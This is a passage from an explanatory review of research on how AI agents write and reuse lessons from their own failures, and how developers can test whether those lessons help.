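A lesson that records how a tool works deserves more trust than one that explains why a whole task failed. One of Allard and colleagues' agents tried to email people by name and got the error "Invalid email address". It then looked up the addresses and sent the message, but still failed the task, which had three other parts. In its lesson, the agent blamed the first email attempt. That diagnosis is doubtful, because the agent had already corrected the mistake. The advice to look up addresses first is still sound, because the error message supports it directly. The explanation of the failure has weaker support, because one failed attempt rarely shows which step was responsible, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

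A single failure may also be bad luck, as with the jammed key. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave eleven language models a choice between two tools and let them see each tool's record. One tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. If the better tool had worked in 204 of 240 runs, or 85.0%, one more failure would lower its success rate only to 84.6%, so the agent would have no good reason to switch.

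Nakayashiki had each model write a lesson after a chance failure of the better tool, then asked the same model in a new session which tool to use next. The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place, although they had the same record and information about the failure in both cases. The lesson clearly affected six models. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the effect was less than ten percentage points.

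The effect was about 4 points when the record stated that failures were independent, compared with 18 when it didn't. Without that statement, switching is less clearly a mistake, since a recent failure could mean the tool has broken. Changing the instruction for writing lessons so that the model could write that nothing needed to change reduced the share of bad choices to 3.1%. Developers could easily adopt this change, but Nakayashiki tested it only where the tools' reliability had stayed the same. An agent that always dismisses single failures would be slow to notice when a tool had stopped working.

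Even a lesson that was true when the agent wrote it can be wrong for the next task. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the direction of a control reverses between levels. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. The record of the earlier level could not have revealed the error, because the direction was correct there. In two of the runs, the agent then rewrote its program to require the direction as an input each time. This lesson is more general than either fixed direction, but the agent needed the second level to learn it.

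Specific instructions help more than abstract advice but are riskier, especially when two tasks look alike. *STRATA* (2026) reports that an agent in a simulated science laboratory retrieved a detailed procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. The agent followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent with no memory could solve.

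### What must check it

The agent's own opinion is not enough to establish that its lesson is sound, because the misunderstanding that caused the failure may also affect the lesson. A verifier should decide whether the agent failed the original task. Developers then need to compare the agent's performance on other tasks with and without the lesson.

SkillOpt accepts a revision only if it improves the validation score. Its held-out scores fluctuated less than those of the other two frameworks, and in at least one configuration no revision passed. The agents never saw the validation scores, but those scores determined which lessons they kept, so their learning depended partly on outside judgement.

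Such tests can require many attempts. If a lesson raises an agent's overall success rate from 50% to 55%, developers need about 1,560 attempts with the lesson and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But a lesson about email addresses affects only some tasks. If it raises success on those from 20% to 60%, about twenty attempts with it and twenty without are enough. Developers should therefore test a lesson mainly on new tasks where it ought to apply, and separately on tasks where it ought not to, to check whether it does harm there.

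Ji and colleagues' system stores a lesson only if a language model judges that the agent has recovered. The model examines the next ten steps to see whether the agent has stopped repeating its mistake and resumed useful work. Human annotators agreed with 81.8% of these judgements. Ji and colleagues also continued 200 attempts from the same point with and without the system's help. With help, the share of recoveries rose from 33.5% to 60.5%. But an agent that stops repeating a search can still buy the wrong product, and the final score improved in only 74 cases and got worse in 25.

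An agent also needs to check its work when it uses an old lesson. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents relied on outdated experience. After doing the earlier task themselves, they succeeded in 46% of runs, and they read back what they had first written, to see whether the tool had stored it correctly, only 30% of the time. When the experimenters gave them a hand-written history of the earlier task that included this check, they copied the check 84% of the time and succeeded in 88% of runs. With a similar history that left out the check, they succeeded in only 58%. A habit of checking can protect an agent from experience that is no longer correct, but these agents seldom developed it on their own.

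A memory of how to check work can also mislead an agent. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents sometimes became falsely confident after retrieving one. The agent still has to run a check that suits the present task and look at the result.

### Why one repair proves little

Agents often repair a failure without learning anything. Kansal and colleagues gave their agent three more rounds at 185 tasks it had failed, with up to two tries per task in each round. Their percentages imply that plain retrying solved 42 of the tasks in the first round, while the agent with stored adapters solved 52. A repair was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with adapters as without them, so a single repair is weak evidence that a stored lesson helped.

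Repeated success is better evidence than a single success. The agent solved 35 of the tasks all three times with adapters, about twice as many as the 18 it solved all three times without them. But 17 of the 52 initial repairs did not last, even though the tasks were the same and the agent still had the adapters.

Even if an agent's repairs last, they may not help it on new tasks. Allard and colleagues tried a version of their method in which the agent used its lessons while it was still collecting more. It did better on the tasks it was learning from, with success on search tasks rising from 53.8% to 59.9%. On new tasks it averaged 50.7%, compared with 56.1% for the agent that didn't use its lessons while collecting them. They suggest that an agent with guidance makes fewer of the basic mistakes that are likely on new tasks, so it has less chance to learn from them.

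An adapter can help with other questions even if it doesn't repair the failure it came from. One of Kansal and colleagues' adapters came from a question about counting publications in an online database of researchers. The agent failed that question again with the adapter loaded, but in one test the adapter helped with 14 successful retries of other questions. One of these asked for the number of revisions to a Wikipedia page, which also required the agent to go through every page of a long record before counting. A developer who kept only the adapters that repaired their original failures would have deleted it.
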